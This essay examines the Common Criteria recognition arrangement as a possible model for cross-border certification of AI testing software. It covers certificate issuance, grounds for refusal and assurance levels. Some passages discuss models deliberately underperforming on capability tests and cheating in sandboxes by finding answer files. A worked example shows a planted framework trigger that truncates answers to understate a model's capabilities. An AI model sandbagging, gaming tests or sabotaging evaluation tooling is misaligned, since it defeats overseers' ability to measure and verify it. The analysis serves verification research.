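# Common Criteria mutual recognition as a model for certifying AI testing software across borders

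## Security certificates, who issues them and why AI testing software might need one

The Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation (Common Criteria) is an international standard for checking the security of IT products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. A developer states how its product resists attack, an independent laboratory checks the product against those claims, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the non-binding Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), 36 states accept one another's certificates within limits, so a firewall certified in Germany does not need a second full examination before a Japanese ministry buys it. Members use the CCRA for ordinary government purchasing. A similar arrangement might serve the harder purpose of letting states that distrust each other accept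 each other's certificates for software that tests AI models.

### Testing a rival's model

Suppose two rival governments agree that neither will build a model able to carry out, say, a large cyberattack without human help. Inspectors then need AI testing software (the programs, task sets and graders used to test a model) to find out what the other side's models can do. The government whose model is being tested fears that the software will copy out secrets or overstate the model's abilities, while the inspecting government fears that it will make a dangerous model look harmless. Whoever wrote the software could have planted either fault.

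Public commitments between the United States and China are far more limited than this. After a summit in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, the US Treasury Secretary said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but neither this nor the September agreement limits the models themselves.

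The technical side of the problem has had more attention. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping to a bilateral agreement. They set three conditions for tests of each other's models. The inspectors must be testing the model that the other side trained or deploys. The developer must be able to protect secrets such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the inspector must be able to keep the test questions secret. The tests must also measure the property in dispute. One route they describe is a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that can run only approved code and hide its data even from the machine's owner. The two sides would run "mutually verified evaluation code" inside it, but somebody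 would have to verify that code, and the other side would have to believe the result.

Nuclear inspectors met the same difficulty with their measuring equipment. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2001), a US government laboratory, defined "authentication" as the process by which the monitoring party gains appropriate assurance that a monitoring system's reports reflect the true state of the monitored item. The host has a separate worry, that the equipment is safe and gives away no more than the parties agreed. (Arms controllers call the host's check "certification", which is a different thing from certification under the Common Criteria.)

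### What AI testing software consists of

A convenient description of the parts comes from NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network brings together nine countries, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and the European Union. In its account, and with a few obvious inferences about how each part could go wrong, the software looks like this:

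- The program that runs the tasks, often called a framework. It sends each task to the model, deals with errors and saves the results. Inspect and Moonshot are two existing examples. The settings that go with it matter a great deal, because a badly worded prompt or a low setting for reasoning effort can make a capable model look weak.
- The task set, which is the collection of individual questions or problems.
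- The graders. Some are simple rules that compare an answer with the correct one. Others are themselves language models, which mark open-ended answers against a written scheme; NAAIMES advises testers to check such a judge against human marks on a representative sample.
- The isolated environment, or sandbox. A model that writes and runs its own code does so inside a container or virtual machine, where it cannot affect the rest of the system. A careless sandbox lets the model cheat, for instance by finding a solution file that someone left there or by looking up the answers online.
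- The logs: everything that went into and came out of the model, the grader's decisions, and a note of the model version, code version and settings. Without them an outsider cannot reconstruct how a score came about.

A dishonest author would need to tamper with only one of these. For example, a framework that cut off the model's longer answers would lower its scores even if every other part worked correctly. Under an agreement that caps what models can do, a developer gains from a low score, and one that knew the questions in the task set could train its model to fail them. Scher and Thiergart count deliberate underperformance among the unsolved problems of model testing. In ordinary benchmarking, the worry is instead that a model has trained on the questions and so scores too high, which is one reason NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private.

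### Sound software and the sound copy

Whether AI testing software is sound is a separate question from whether the copy now running in the inspected data centre is the sound version, though the two are easy to confuse.

Deciding whether software is sound takes experts, time and access to the code, and the answer is a judgement. Checking that a copy matches the version they examined is simpler. The usual tool is a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. If a laboratory publishes the hash of the version it examined, an inspector can calculate the hash of the copy on site and compare the two. Scher and Thiergart propose this technique to show that the AI model under test is the one in use, and it would also work for the testing software. However, the owner of the machine that calculates the hash could rig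 it to display the expected hash whatever software it was running. Scher and Thiergart would therefore do the calculation inside a trusted execution environment and have the chip sign the result, though in 2024 they doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

An inspector needs to know both that the testing software is sound and that the host is running a faithful copy of it. Skewed software gives skewed results even when it is copied faithfully, and sound software doesn't help if the host has swapped it for something else. Certificates like those issued under the Common Criteria mainly address whether the software is sound. They help the inspector check the copy only because they name an exact version to compare it against.

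AI testing software might need a certificate because the developer and the agency may be unable to check all of its code and test questions themselves. The questions have to stay secret from the developer, and the agency may lack the people to examine each new version. Government buyers face a milder version of the same problem. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of how Common Criteria examinations go wrong that draws partly on work in an accredited US laboratory, starts from the observation that an agency buying a firewall cannot practically audit its internals and relies on certification instead.

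### How a firewall gets its certificate

The company that makes the firewall begins by writing a security target, the document that sets out the security claims the laboratory will check. According to a 1998 brochure from the Common Criteria Project, the group of seven agencies from six countries that drew up the standard, a security target describes the threats the product faces, the assumptions about its surroundings, the objectives and the detailed requirements, and summarizes how the product meets them. For a firewall, one threat might be an outsider who sends forged traffic, and one assumption might be that the device stands in a locked room. The requirements might include that an administrator must log in before changing a rule and that the device records every change.

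The company also decides which parts of the product the laboratory examines. Those parts, in a named version, are the target of evaluation, and the laboratory does not examine anything else. This choice can make a certificate much less valuable, because a product can be certified even if nobody examined its most-used features. Patel points out that if, under the security target, a separate company directory checks passwords, the laboratory assumes that password checking works and no longer tests it.

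To make products comparable, a company can base its security target on a protection profile, a reusable set of security requirements for one type of product. The US scheme now requires this and allows no additions or omissions. Elsewhere, a company may write its own requirements. Two certified firewalls may then have met quite different requirements, because the laboratory examines each product only against its own security target. Many certificates also carry an evaluation assurance level, a grade from 1 to 7 for how thoroughly the laboratory checked the claims. Common Criteria India, the Indian government's scheme, warns that a higher level does not necessarily mean better security.

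The company then hires a laboratory, where evaluators unpack the firewall and follow the company's own manuals to configure it as the security target describes. If following the manuals does not produce that configuration, that counts as a failure. The evaluators run the prescribed tests, search for vulnerabilities and record evidence for each verdict. They follow a companion document, the Common Evaluation Methodology, which breaks the work into small units. Patel gives examples of the problems they find. In one, the security target lists twelve sets of encryption algorithms, but the device offers only nine when the evaluator connects to it. In another, the device accepts a digital certificate that it should reject as invalid. The evaluators stop testing the affected requirements while the company amends its claims or its product. The process takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands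 of dollars.

The laboratory sends its findings in an evaluation technical report to the certification body, which in many countries is part of the national cybersecurity agency. Officials check whether the evidence supports the laboratory's verdicts, and may send questions back. If they are satisfied, they issue the certificate. The public sees only the security target and a shorter certification report, not the evaluation technical report. Both public documents must accompany the certificate, according to the Canadian Cyber Centre's *Certified products*. A foreign buyer who wants to know what the laboratory did therefore depends on the certification body's summary.

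### Accreditation, certification and recognition

Accreditation, certification and recognition are acts by different bodies about different things, though people outside the field use the words almost interchangeably. Accreditation is a formal finding that a laboratory or certification body is competent and impartial, and it covers the organisation, not the firewall. Certification is the certification body's confirmation that a laboratory examined this particular firewall properly and that the evidence supports the conclusions. Recognition is another state's decision to treat that certificate as equal to its own. A foreign government can decline to recognise any certificate based on a laboratory's work, even if the laboratory is fully accredited.

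The official Common Criteria portal lists 18 members that issue certificates, called authorising participants, and 18 that recognise certificates but issue none under the arrangement, called consuming participants. The United Kingdom, which helped to write the standard, is now a consuming participant.

"Evaluation" is the most confusing term because the Common Criteria and AI research use it differently. In the Common Criteria, it means a laboratory's examination of an IT product against stated security claims. AI researchers use it for the testing of models, as in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a US government notice of January 2026 about measuring language models and AI agents. NAAIMES defines an evaluation as the set of tasks presented to a model, and adds that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing as a whole. A laboratory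 that examined AI testing software under the Common Criteria would therefore be evaluating software that is itself used for evaluation. It is clearer to call the laboratory's work a "security evaluation" and to use "model test" for a run of AI testing software on a model.

### What a certificate claims

The CCRA prescribes the core wording of a certificate in Annex J. The issuing body confirms that an accredited or approved laboratory evaluated the named product using the common methodology, and that the laboratory's conclusions are consistent with the evidence. The certificate applies only to the specific version and configuration that the laboratory evaluated, and only together with the full certification report. It is not an endorsement of the product by the issuing body or any organisation that recognises the certificate, and it carries no warranty.

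A certificate covers only the version and configuration that were evaluated. If a company fixes a bug in its firewall the week after certification, the certificate does not, strictly speaking, cover the fixed product. It also does not cover a product once the customer switches on a feature that the evaluated configuration leaves off. The certification body does not declare even the evaluated version free of vulnerabilities. Canada's government warns buyers on the Cyber Centre's *Common Criteria* page against judging risk by a certificate alone, and lists other factors to weigh: the vendor's reputation, its reliability and the country of origin. Even a founding member of the arrangement therefore does not treat a certificate as settling whether a product's nationality matters, and nationality is most of the problem between rival countries.

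### From the Orange Book to the CCRA

The US Department of Defense issued the first security criteria in 1983, known as the Orange Book after the color of its cover. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published joint European criteria in 1990, and Canada published its own in 1993. A result under one set had no exact equivalent under another. The Federal Criteria, a US draft, was an attempt to combine them, and it led to the joint work on the Common Criteria. Version 1.0 was released for comment in January 1996, and version 2.0 followed in May 1998 after two years of review and trials. The Common Criteria Project was already presenting it as a way to achieve worldwide mutual recognition of results.

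Government bodies from Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed a first recognition arrangement in October 1998. The Common Criteria arrangement of May 2000 added further countries, including Finland, Greece, Italy and Norway. Its signatories were agencies and ministries, ranging from Finland's finance ministry to the signals intelligence agencies of Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The present arrangement replaced it on 8 September 2014, the ratification date given on the German certification body BSI's page *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. All six countries behind the original standard were NATO allies. Membership has since spread well beyond NATO to countries including India, Malaysia and Qatar, but China and Russia are not members.

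## What a state promises when it recognises a foreign certificate, and when it may refuse

The promise CCRA members make to one another dates from the Common Criteria arrangement of May 2000, whose signatories wanted certified products to be "procured or used without the need for further evaluation". The 2014 text keeps that arrangement's eighteen articles in the same order and much of their substance. Its main change is to narrow recognition to assurance level 2 and below, except under collaborative protection profiles (cPPs), which international technical communities write and the CCRA endorses.

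### Issuing and recognising

Under Article 1, the participants are government bodies representing their countries. An authorising participant sponsors a certification body in its own country and authorises that body's certificates. A consuming participant does not need its own certification body or laboratories.

The signatories of May 2000 separated issuing certificates from recognising them because they thought that recognising another country's certificates involved decisions only a government could make. They accepted that a private organisation could be trusted to certify products. A company may therefore run a certification body, provided that a government agency authorises the certificates.

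The agencies are quite different kinds of organisation. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists Spain's as a certification body within the National Intelligence Centre, Turkey's as the national standards institution, and Poland's as a research institute. Foreign developers have some reason to care about the difference, since in Spain part of an intelligence service reviews the laboratory's evidence about their product.

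A consuming participant recognises certificates issued by other participants but issues none for them to recognise. When Cyprus joined in July 2025, its Digital Security Authority said the country would now recognise Common Criteria certificates for IT products and protection profiles. In return, Cypriot agencies can buy from a long list of products whose examination others have paid for, and Cyprus gets a seat on the committee that runs the arrangement.

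### Which certificates qualify

Article 5 sets the conditions for recognition. In the May 2000 version, the laboratory must have used the agreed criteria and methods and worked within a scheme run by an approved certification body in the authorising participant's own country. The certificate and the certification report must also serve the aims of the arrangement. Certificates that meet these conditions are "equivalent for the purposes of this Arrangement". A Japanese ministry looking at a German certificate therefore asks whether the German body has standing under the CCRA and whether the laboratory followed the common method, not whether a Japanese laboratory would have been stricter.

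That leaves a lot to the laboratory's discretion. The signatories wrote that even very careful criteria and methods could not cover every eventuality, so evaluators and the officials overseeing them would often have to rely on professional judgement. They therefore planned to build up trust in each other's "technical judgement and competence". A state that recognises a certificate is accepting the opinion of foreign experts about a product its own experts haven't examined. This requires more trust than checking a hash, which an inspector can recalculate without relying on anyone's opinion.

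A recognising state cannot count on seeing the evidence behind a certificate. Article 8 of the May 2000 text asks participants to share relevant information as far as their national laws permit, but a laboratory or certification body may pass on a company's commercial secrets only with the company's written consent. If the company objects, the recognising state must rely on the public documents.

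The promise is mildly worded. In Article 2 the participants "plan to recognise" each other's certificates, in accordance with their own laws, and in Article 5 each "should" do so. The promise also has a time limit. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, the board that maintains the standard decided in 2017 to keep certificates on the common list for five years. Since June 2019 it has moved older ones to an archive.

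### Joining, voting and leaving

A country can join under Article 9 only if every existing participant, consuming or authorising, consents. Under the May 2000 text, participants also had to observe a new certification body's work in a shadow certification and agree unanimously before it could issue recognised certificates. Many countries begin as consuming participants and may never become authorising ones. Poland joined as a consuming participant in December 2018 and became an authorising one in February 2023.

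Once a country has joined, it can be outvoted. Annex H gives each country one vote on the Management Committee, which takes its other decisions by majority. Votes are counted by country because some countries have signed through more than one agency. In 2000, both the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency (NSA) signed for the United States. With 36 members, majority voting works for routine business. If two rival governments copied the rule for their own arrangement, they would tie every time they disagreed, so they would need either a third party with a casting vote or a way to carry on without a decision.

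Under Article 16, a participant can leave the arrangement by notifying the others in writing. The May 2000 text does not require a reason or a notice period. A participant can also withdraw its certification body and stay on as a consumer.

Under Article 18, the participants accept that the arrangement does not bind them in national, international or European law, and agree not to try to enforce it in court. It also gives outsiders no rights, so a firewall company cannot sue under the CCRA if a member government refuses its certificate. A state that recognises a certificate does not guarantee that the foreign body did its work well.

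In ordinary purchasing, this looseness does limited damage. If a member stops recognising certificates, the company pays for another security evaluation or loses a customer, and both sides have a commercial interest in avoiding that. An agreement to inspect AI models would be more fragile on the same terms. The rules would allow a government that expected an embarrassing result to withdraw its recognition of the AI testing software the week before the inspectors arrived.

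### The members, and two that stopped issuing

Common Criteria membership has grown mostly through consuming participants. The arrangement had 28 participants in June 2017, when Ethiopia joined, and 31 by September 2019. Jordan and Belgium brought the number to 33 in December 2024, and Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus brought it to 36 between June and August 2025. All of these newcomers joined as consuming participants.

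The current list of 18 authorising and 18 consuming participants may already be slightly out of date, because the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome scheduled a signing ceremony for 29 September 2026. *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony (P10e)* (ICCC, 2026) does not name any country. The ceremony takes place every year, so it may have welcomed a member that was already on the list.

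There were also 18 authorising participants in January 2019, when Singapore became one. Since then, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have stopped issuing certificates, and Poland and Qatar have started.

The United Kingdom announced its change in October 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that good security depends on several things, including sound product development, the design of the wider system and a quick response to threats. Evaluating individual products could contribute, but the NCSC saw the relevance of such evaluation as "diminishing", and few British buyers or developers were asking for certificates. The NCSC concluded that running a national scheme was no longer a sensible use of its resources. It said it would continue to recognise other members' certificates "as providing a level of confidence" in the products and to help write cPPs.

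New Zealand had only ever run a scheme jointly with Australia, through the Australasian Certification Authority. It gave up its authorising status because that status overstated how much work it was doing. The change took effect in October 2021, but the public notice didn't appear until November 2022. Australia kept the programme and changed "Australasian" to "Australian" in the name.

Both governments found that issuing certificates cost more than it was worth, while recognising them costs very little. Neither complained about other countries' certificates. The British case is more awkward for anyone who hopes to use certificates for a more serious purpose, since the NCSC gave up its own scheme partly because it thought product evaluation mattered less than it used to. A state that no longer supervises laboratories will also probably become worse at telling whether a foreign laboratory has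 done its job, which is a serious problem if it distrusts the country where the laboratory is based.

### Grounds for refusal in the arrangement itself

Article 3 contains the main exceptions, and its wording differs between the two versions only in details such as the name of the European Union. A participant may refuse to recognise a certificate if recognition would conflict with national, international or European law or regulation. It doesn't need the other participants' approval, and because each government writes its own regulations, it can to some extent create the conflict it uses to justify refusal.

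European law affects the CCRA more than it did in 2000. The European Union now has its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, called EUCC, and member states have to fit it together with the CCRA. *Netherlands Update and Oversight on CCRA-Recognised Certification (C12b)* (2026), a Dutch talk on the ICCC's Rome programme, covered the requirements for the two schemes to co-exist, including licences for certification bodies and laboratories. These requirements add supervision but need not lead a state to refuse any certificates.

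Under the second half of Article 3, a government considering a product for an application that involves protecting classified information may decline to recognise the product's certificate "in respect of that application only". The certificate remains valid for the government's other purchases. Under Article 7 of the May 2000 text, an authorising participant normally publishes brief details of the products that other members have certified, but it may leave one out for this kind of reason.

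A participant may also refuse recognition after an unresolved dispute. Under Article 11, participants who disagree should first try to negotiate a settlement. If they fail, the matter goes to the Management Committee, which is expected to record its findings. If further discussion doesn't resolve it, any participant may stop recognising the certificates concerned and notify the committee. The refusal covers only those certificates, so a dispute over one firewall need not end recognition of every certificate from the issuing country. However, the committee cannot compel anyone to accept its findings, so a state determined to refuse can do so once it has followed the procedure.

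Annex K.1 covers cryptography separately because governments have long insisted on choosing their own algorithms and key lengths. Members can write a collaborative Protection Profile (cPP) together and still apply national requirements to its cryptography, so a certificate against the shared profile may not meet a particular member's requirements.

Printers and copiers provide a recent example. Their technical community, HCD iTC (2025), had written a cPP that relied on an American standard for digital signatures, which the US authorities withdrew in February 2024. In August 2025 the US scheme clarified that products on its own list must use RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. (RSA is a common method for signing data, and longer keys are harder to break.) The old standard also allowed 2,048-bit keys, but 3,072 bits was effectively the only length it offered that met the US requirement. The community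 therefore permitted the newer standard, which offers more key lengths, for evaluations aimed at the US list, without requiring everyone to use it. A printer with 2,048-bit keys could then presumably earn a valid certificate elsewhere and still not qualify for the US list.

### American rules for national security systems

A government can also require something more before it buys a product, without challenging the certificate. The United States does this for its national security systems, which US law defines to include intelligence, military command and weapons systems, as well as systems that hold classified information. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets the policy for them. Its Policy 11, which was revised in June 2013 and which the NSA cites in its guidance to customers, covers commercial products that protect information on these systems. The products "shall comply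 with the requirements of the NIAP program", as quoted in NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023). NIAP, the National Information Assurance Partnership, is the office that runs the US Common Criteria scheme. The products' cryptography must also have FIPS validation where applicable.

The United States used to accept foreign certificates more readily. An older Defense Department rule, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *DoD 8500*, let a commercial product qualify by any one of three routes: the Common Criteria recognition arrangement, NIAP's own programme or FIPS validation. The national acquisition policy of that period dated from January 2000, according to CNSS's *NSTISSP No. 11, Revised Fact Sheet* (2003). As the older rule was worded, a certificate from any authorising member was enough, whereas the 2013 policy requires the product to satisfy NIAP,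 whoever certified it.

NIAP keeps a Product Compliant List of the products that do. A company that succeeds in the US scheme receives a certificate and a place on the list. A company that has gone through another member's scheme has to apply. The Swedish certification body, CSEC, set out how this works in CSEC's *Scheme Note 21* (2019):

- Before it starts, CSEC tells NIAP the name of the product and its vendor, the start date and the NIAP-approved protection profile that the company is using.
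- During the work, CSEC checks that the laboratory has taken account of NIAP's published decisions on how to read that profile. It also assesses whether the security target matches the profile exactly, but it makes no commitment on the point.
- The company then sends NIAP the security target, the administrator's manuals, the certification report, the certificate and an assurance activity report. CSEC does not review the last of these, because it has no authority over the list.
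- NIAP may carry out further reviews. If these show that parts of the security evaluation need updating, the company, or the laboratory on its behalf, can ask for a limited re-evaluation. CSEC may then make a new certification decision and charge a fee for it.

CSEC warns its customers that a Swedish certificate does not automatically lead to a listing and that it has no influence over NIAP's decision.

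The Swedes offer no assurance that the product matches the profile exactly, which is the question NIAP cares about most, and NIAP may be the first authority to read the assurance activity report. It would therefore be a little unfair to say that NIAP is repeating Swedish work. Even so, this is a long way from buying a product "without the need for further evaluation". If NIAP is not satisfied, a Swedish body may even reopen its own certification at the company's request.

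NIAP's requirements also go beyond the common standard and continue to change. atsec, a company that runs testing laboratories, cites a policy letter that requires a protection profile to cover a product's core functionality, meaning the main purpose for which the vendor markets it. In atsec's reading, a vendor must now use every profile that corresponds to that purpose. A firewall vendor, for example, could not have its product evaluated only as a generic network device and leave out the traffic filtering. At least for the American market, this closes one of the loopholes created by letting vendors choose their own target of evaluation.

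Another policy letter, from May 2025, deals with known flaws. According to atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*, the main reason for keeping a product off the list will be a "crucial" security-relevant vulnerability, though the laboratory asks what counts as crucial. NIAP also requires evaluators to use certain terms when they search for published vulnerabilities. atsec reports that compliance with the CNSA suite, the algorithms the NSA approves for national security systems, becomes mandatory from 2027.

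In the United States, NIAP handles both the recognition of foreign certificates and the rule that limits their use. *US NIAP Overview*, a set of slides by its director (Rolf, 2025), describes NIAP as the enforcement mechanism for that rule, Policy 11. NIAP also represents the United States in the CCRA, where one of its tasks is to help eliminate trade barriers. It completed 81 security evaluations in the 2024 financial year and had 52 protection profiles. Because NIAP insists on exact conformance with a profile it has approved, a new type of product appears to have no way onto the list until somebody writes a profile for it.

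Classified systems need a further approval. The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme (CSfC) protects classified information with layers of commercial products drawn from NIAP's list. After NIAP approves a product, the vendor goes through a separate process with CSfC. For some technologies, including virtual private network gateways, mobile platforms and disk encryption, CSfC requires options that vendors may skip for NIAP approval, according to the NSA's *CSfC Components List*.

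### Accepting a certificate for the office and declining it for secrets

Suppose a ministry buys a German-certified firewall for its office network but refuses to use the same version on a network that carries secret messages. Has its government recognised the German certificate?

A government that recognises a firewall's certificate for its office but declines it for its cables has complied with Article 3 both times. This may seem evasive. The certificate confirms that a laboratory examined the firewall properly and that the evidence supports the laboratory's conclusions. If that is true in the office, it is equally true in the cable room, so a government that doubts it should doubt it everywhere.

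Recognising a certificate means deciding to rely on it, and how much evidence a buyer needs depends on what happens if that evidence is wrong. A firewall failure might disrupt a ministry's office network for a week, but on a classified network it could expose the government's confidential sources. A careful buyer can believe everything in the certificate and still want more evidence before using the product on a classified network, particularly if the evaluators looked only for simpler kinds of attack.

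A better test of the government's good faith is how it treats its own certificates. If it also refuses domestically certified firewalls for the secret network until they pass a further examination, it is giving the German certificate the same weight as its own, which is what recognition means. The CSfC process looks like this, since even products that NIAP has validated must go through it. If the government installs domestically certified firewalls on the secret network without further examination and refuses only the German one, it has not recognised the German certificate for that use, even though Article 3 allows the refusal.

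NIAP's list falls somewhere between the two. A product that passes a US evaluation is certified and listed, while one certified in Sweden must still apply for listing. The Americans could reply that nobody gets easier treatment, because NIAP oversees every product on the list, either during a US evaluation or after a foreign one. That is a fair defence, but it also means that NIAP's approval is what counts. The United States will use the Swedish laboratory's tests as evidence, but for these purchases it does not treat the Swedish certification body's verdict as equal to its own.

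Whether the CCRA permits this is less clear than in the classified case, because some national security systems hold no classified information. For those systems, the United States would have to rely on the exception for national law and regulation, or argue that it has not refused any certificate and has only asked for more. The participants have ruled out going to court, so the question may never be settled.

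Inspecting a rival's AI model would be much closer to the case of the secret network than to that of the office. The host government might well classify the model's weights, and AI testing software that runs alongside them would then arguably fall under the exception for classified information. The host could decline the certificate just when the inspectors needed it, and remain a member in good standing. The signatories of May 2000 expected governments to handle some sensitive systems through separate agreements between two or more states, and specified that the Article 3 exceptions would not apply to those agreements. Rival governments would need such an agreement, and it would have to name model tests as the use for which each side accepts the other's certificates and settle in advance whether the host may ever refuse.

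## Assurance levels and the ceiling on mutual recognition

A separate agreement between rivals would also have to settle how deep an examination each side accepts from the other's laboratories. CCRA members freely recognise certificates from light examinations, but recognise those from deeper ones only under special conditions. Since 2014 the general limit has been evaluation assurance level (EAL) 2 out of 7, and evaluators do not have to look at a product's source code until EAL 4.

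### What evaluators receive and do at each level

Part 5 of the current standard, Common Criteria (2022), defines the seven assurance levels. Each level includes the requirements of the one below and adds to them.

| Level and official name | New material the evaluators receive | New work they do | Attacker the product should withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL 1, functionally tested | The product as sold, its manuals, a short security target and a basic description of its interfaces | Test the security functions against the description; search public sources for known flaws | Basic |
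| EAL 2, structurally tested | A full security target, a basic design and the developer's test results | Repeat a sample of the developer's tests; analyse the design for weaknesses and try to exploit them | Basic |
| EAL 3, methodically tested and checked | A fuller design and an analysis of what the developer's tests cover | Check that coverage and the security of the development site | Basic |
| EAL 4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Source code, a modular design and a complete description of the interfaces | Examine source code; follow up anything in the evidence that worries them | Enhanced-Basic |
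| EAL 5, semi-formally designed and tested | Design documents in a semi-formal notation; a well-structured product | Search for weaknesses by a method planned in advance | Moderate |
| EAL 6, semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies; a complete mapping between design and source code | Check the model and the mapping; carry out a more advanced planned search | High |
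| EAL 7, formally verified design and tested | A formal specification and a formal high-level design | Repeat all of the developer's tests; check that testing extends to the source code | High |

A laboratory can carry out an EAL 1 examination without the developer's help. EAL 2 needs the developer's co-operation, but no more effort than good commercial practice already involves. According to the standard, EAL 4 is the highest level at which a company can probably adapt an existing product at reasonable cost. EAL 7 is practical only for products with a very narrow security function.

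The standard's term for source code is "implementation representation", which also covers hardware designs. At EAL 4 the developer must provide it for all of the security functions, although under the level's stated objectives the evaluators use only a subset. ISO publishes the same criteria as an international standard, and it replaced its 2022 edition, ISO (2022), in April 2026. The draft of the new edition, ISO (2024), keeps the seven levels and still introduces source code at EAL 4.

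### How evaluators look for weaknesses

Common Criteria's companion methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022), divides vulnerability analysis into three activities. Evaluators identify potential weaknesses, assess whether an attacker of a given strength could use them to violate one of the product's security requirements, and test this by attacking the product. In practice they move back and forth between these activities, because one attack often suggests another.

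At EAL 1, evaluators search mainly public sources for weaknesses. At EAL 2 and 3, they also consider general kinds of attack, such as bypassing a check or tampering with the data it relies on, and draw on what they know of similar products. EAL 4 adds "areas of concern", such as an interface so complicated that it may well contain a mistake. From EAL 5 up, evaluators must write down beforehand which evidence they will read and what they will look for.

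All of this depends on the evaluators' judgment. The methodology allows them to identify weaknesses at any level by remembering flaws in similar products while reading a document, though it describes this as "not reproducible in approach". In its sample record of a visit to a developer's premises, one question is whether the fence is strong and high enough to keep intruders out, and the recorded answer is that the evaluators considered it strong and high enough.

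When the evaluators find a way to attack the product, they can score how hard the attack is. This score, the attack potential, is the sum of points for five factors:

- **Time** to find the weakness and use it, from 0 points for a day or less to 19 for more than six months.
- **Expertise**, from 0 for a layman to 8 for experts in several unrelated fields.
- **Knowledge of the product**, from 0 for public information to 11 for information that only a few insiders hold.
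- **Access**, which the methodology calls the window of opportunity, from 0 if it is unlimited to 10 if the attacker needs at least a month or at least a hundred copies of the product.
- **Equipment**, from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several kinds of specially made ones.

The total decides whether the attack sinks the security evaluation. The methodology states its thresholds in terms of vulnerability components, which correspond to assurance levels as follows:

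| Score of a successful attack | Rating | Levels the product can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | EAL 1–3 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | EAL 1–4 |
| 20–24 | High | EAL 1–5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | EAL 1–7 |

A product can therefore receive a certificate even though the evaluators know how to break it, if the attack is hard enough. The methodology calls such a remaining weakness a residual vulnerability. It also warns that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. Several weaknesses together, it adds, may make a product easier to attack than any one score indicates.

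### Scoring a hidden trigger

Suppose an intelligence agency wants AI testing software to understate what its own country's models can do. It adds a few lines to the framework, the program that runs the tasks. When a model's first reply contains a rare phrase, the framework cuts short all of the model's later answers, which lowers its score. Suppose also that the security target requires the framework to pass complete answers to the grader. Without that requirement, the trigger would not count as a vulnerability.

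The attack's score depends on how the agency gets the lines into the software. It might break into the company that writes the framework, or it might tell the company to add them. The point values below come from the methodology, but the choice of row for each factor is illustrative.

| Factor | The agency breaks in | The company obeys an order | The company obeys, and its inside knowledge counts as free |
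|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to three months: 10 | Up to a week: 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | Experts in network intrusion and in model testing: 8 | A proficient programmer: 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | Sensitive details of how the company builds its software: 7 | A secret shared by a few insiders: 11 | 0 |
| Access | Less than a month: 4 | Unlimited: 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **29, Beyond High** | **15, Moderate** | **4, Basic** |

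No assurance level covers a break-in that scores 29 points. Even at EAL 7, a product only has to resist attackers rated High, which means attacks of up to 24 points. This limit is a poor fit for a threat from a state, which can readily pay for experts and wait three months. The methodology acknowledges that a highly motivated attacker will probably acquire whatever expertise and resources the attack requires, but motivation adds no points to the total.

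The score of 29 also depends on the evaluator's judgment. Another evaluator could reasonably decide that two months and one kind of expert would be enough, which would score 7 for time and 6 for expertise. The total would then fall to 24, and the product would fail at EAL 6 and 7.

The score measures how hard a product is to attack. It works reasonably well when the developer is trying to keep attackers out, but it hardly makes sense when the developer is the attacker. Taken literally, the table gives 11 points for knowledge that only a few insiders have, because an outsider would struggle to get it, but the developer had that knowledge from the start. A better-kept secret would then make the product look more secure. The software could still reach EAL 4 with those points but would fail at every level without them. Failing seems the right result for software that its own developer has sabotaged.

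Evaluators can only score a trigger that they have found. If they did find one, a certification body would presumably refuse the certificate whatever the score. The methodology describes two main techniques for finding a back door. Evaluators may happen to find an interface that an attacker could misuse, or they may run the product in a debugging mode, note which modules never run when they use the documented interfaces, and read the code of those modules. At EAL 2, they do not have the code to read. Even with the code, they could miss a trigger inside a module that runs in every test, such as the one that handles the model's answers. The methodology also suggests checking the libraries that the compiler adds to the finished program, but only when the examination includes two components that standard packages first combine at EAL 6.

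### The limits in the 2014 arrangement

Under Article 2 of the 2014 arrangement, a certificate not based on a cPP is recognized up to EAL 2, plus flaw remediation, which means the developer's procedures for handling reported flaws and sending out fixes. A certificate based on a cPP can include work up to EAL 4 if the cPP's writers show, as Annex K requires, that laboratories in different national schemes can reproduce that work.

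A company may still have its product examined above the limit, but according to BSI, other members recognise the results of that work only at the limit. If a German laboratory examined a framework's source code for an EAL 4 certificate without a cPP, a Japanese ministry would treat the certificate as EAL 2. The ministry could read about the source code review in the certification report, but the arrangement does not require it to give the review any weight.

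The Common Criteria arrangement of May 2000 capped mutual recognition at EAL 4 for every kind of product, with or without a protection profile. Members continued to apply the old rules until September 2017 to work already under way and to updates to old certificates. The 2014 text also dropped a sentence from the preamble in which the participants had said they would treat a product's assurance level as their "metric" when they used expert judgement.

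### Exact conformance

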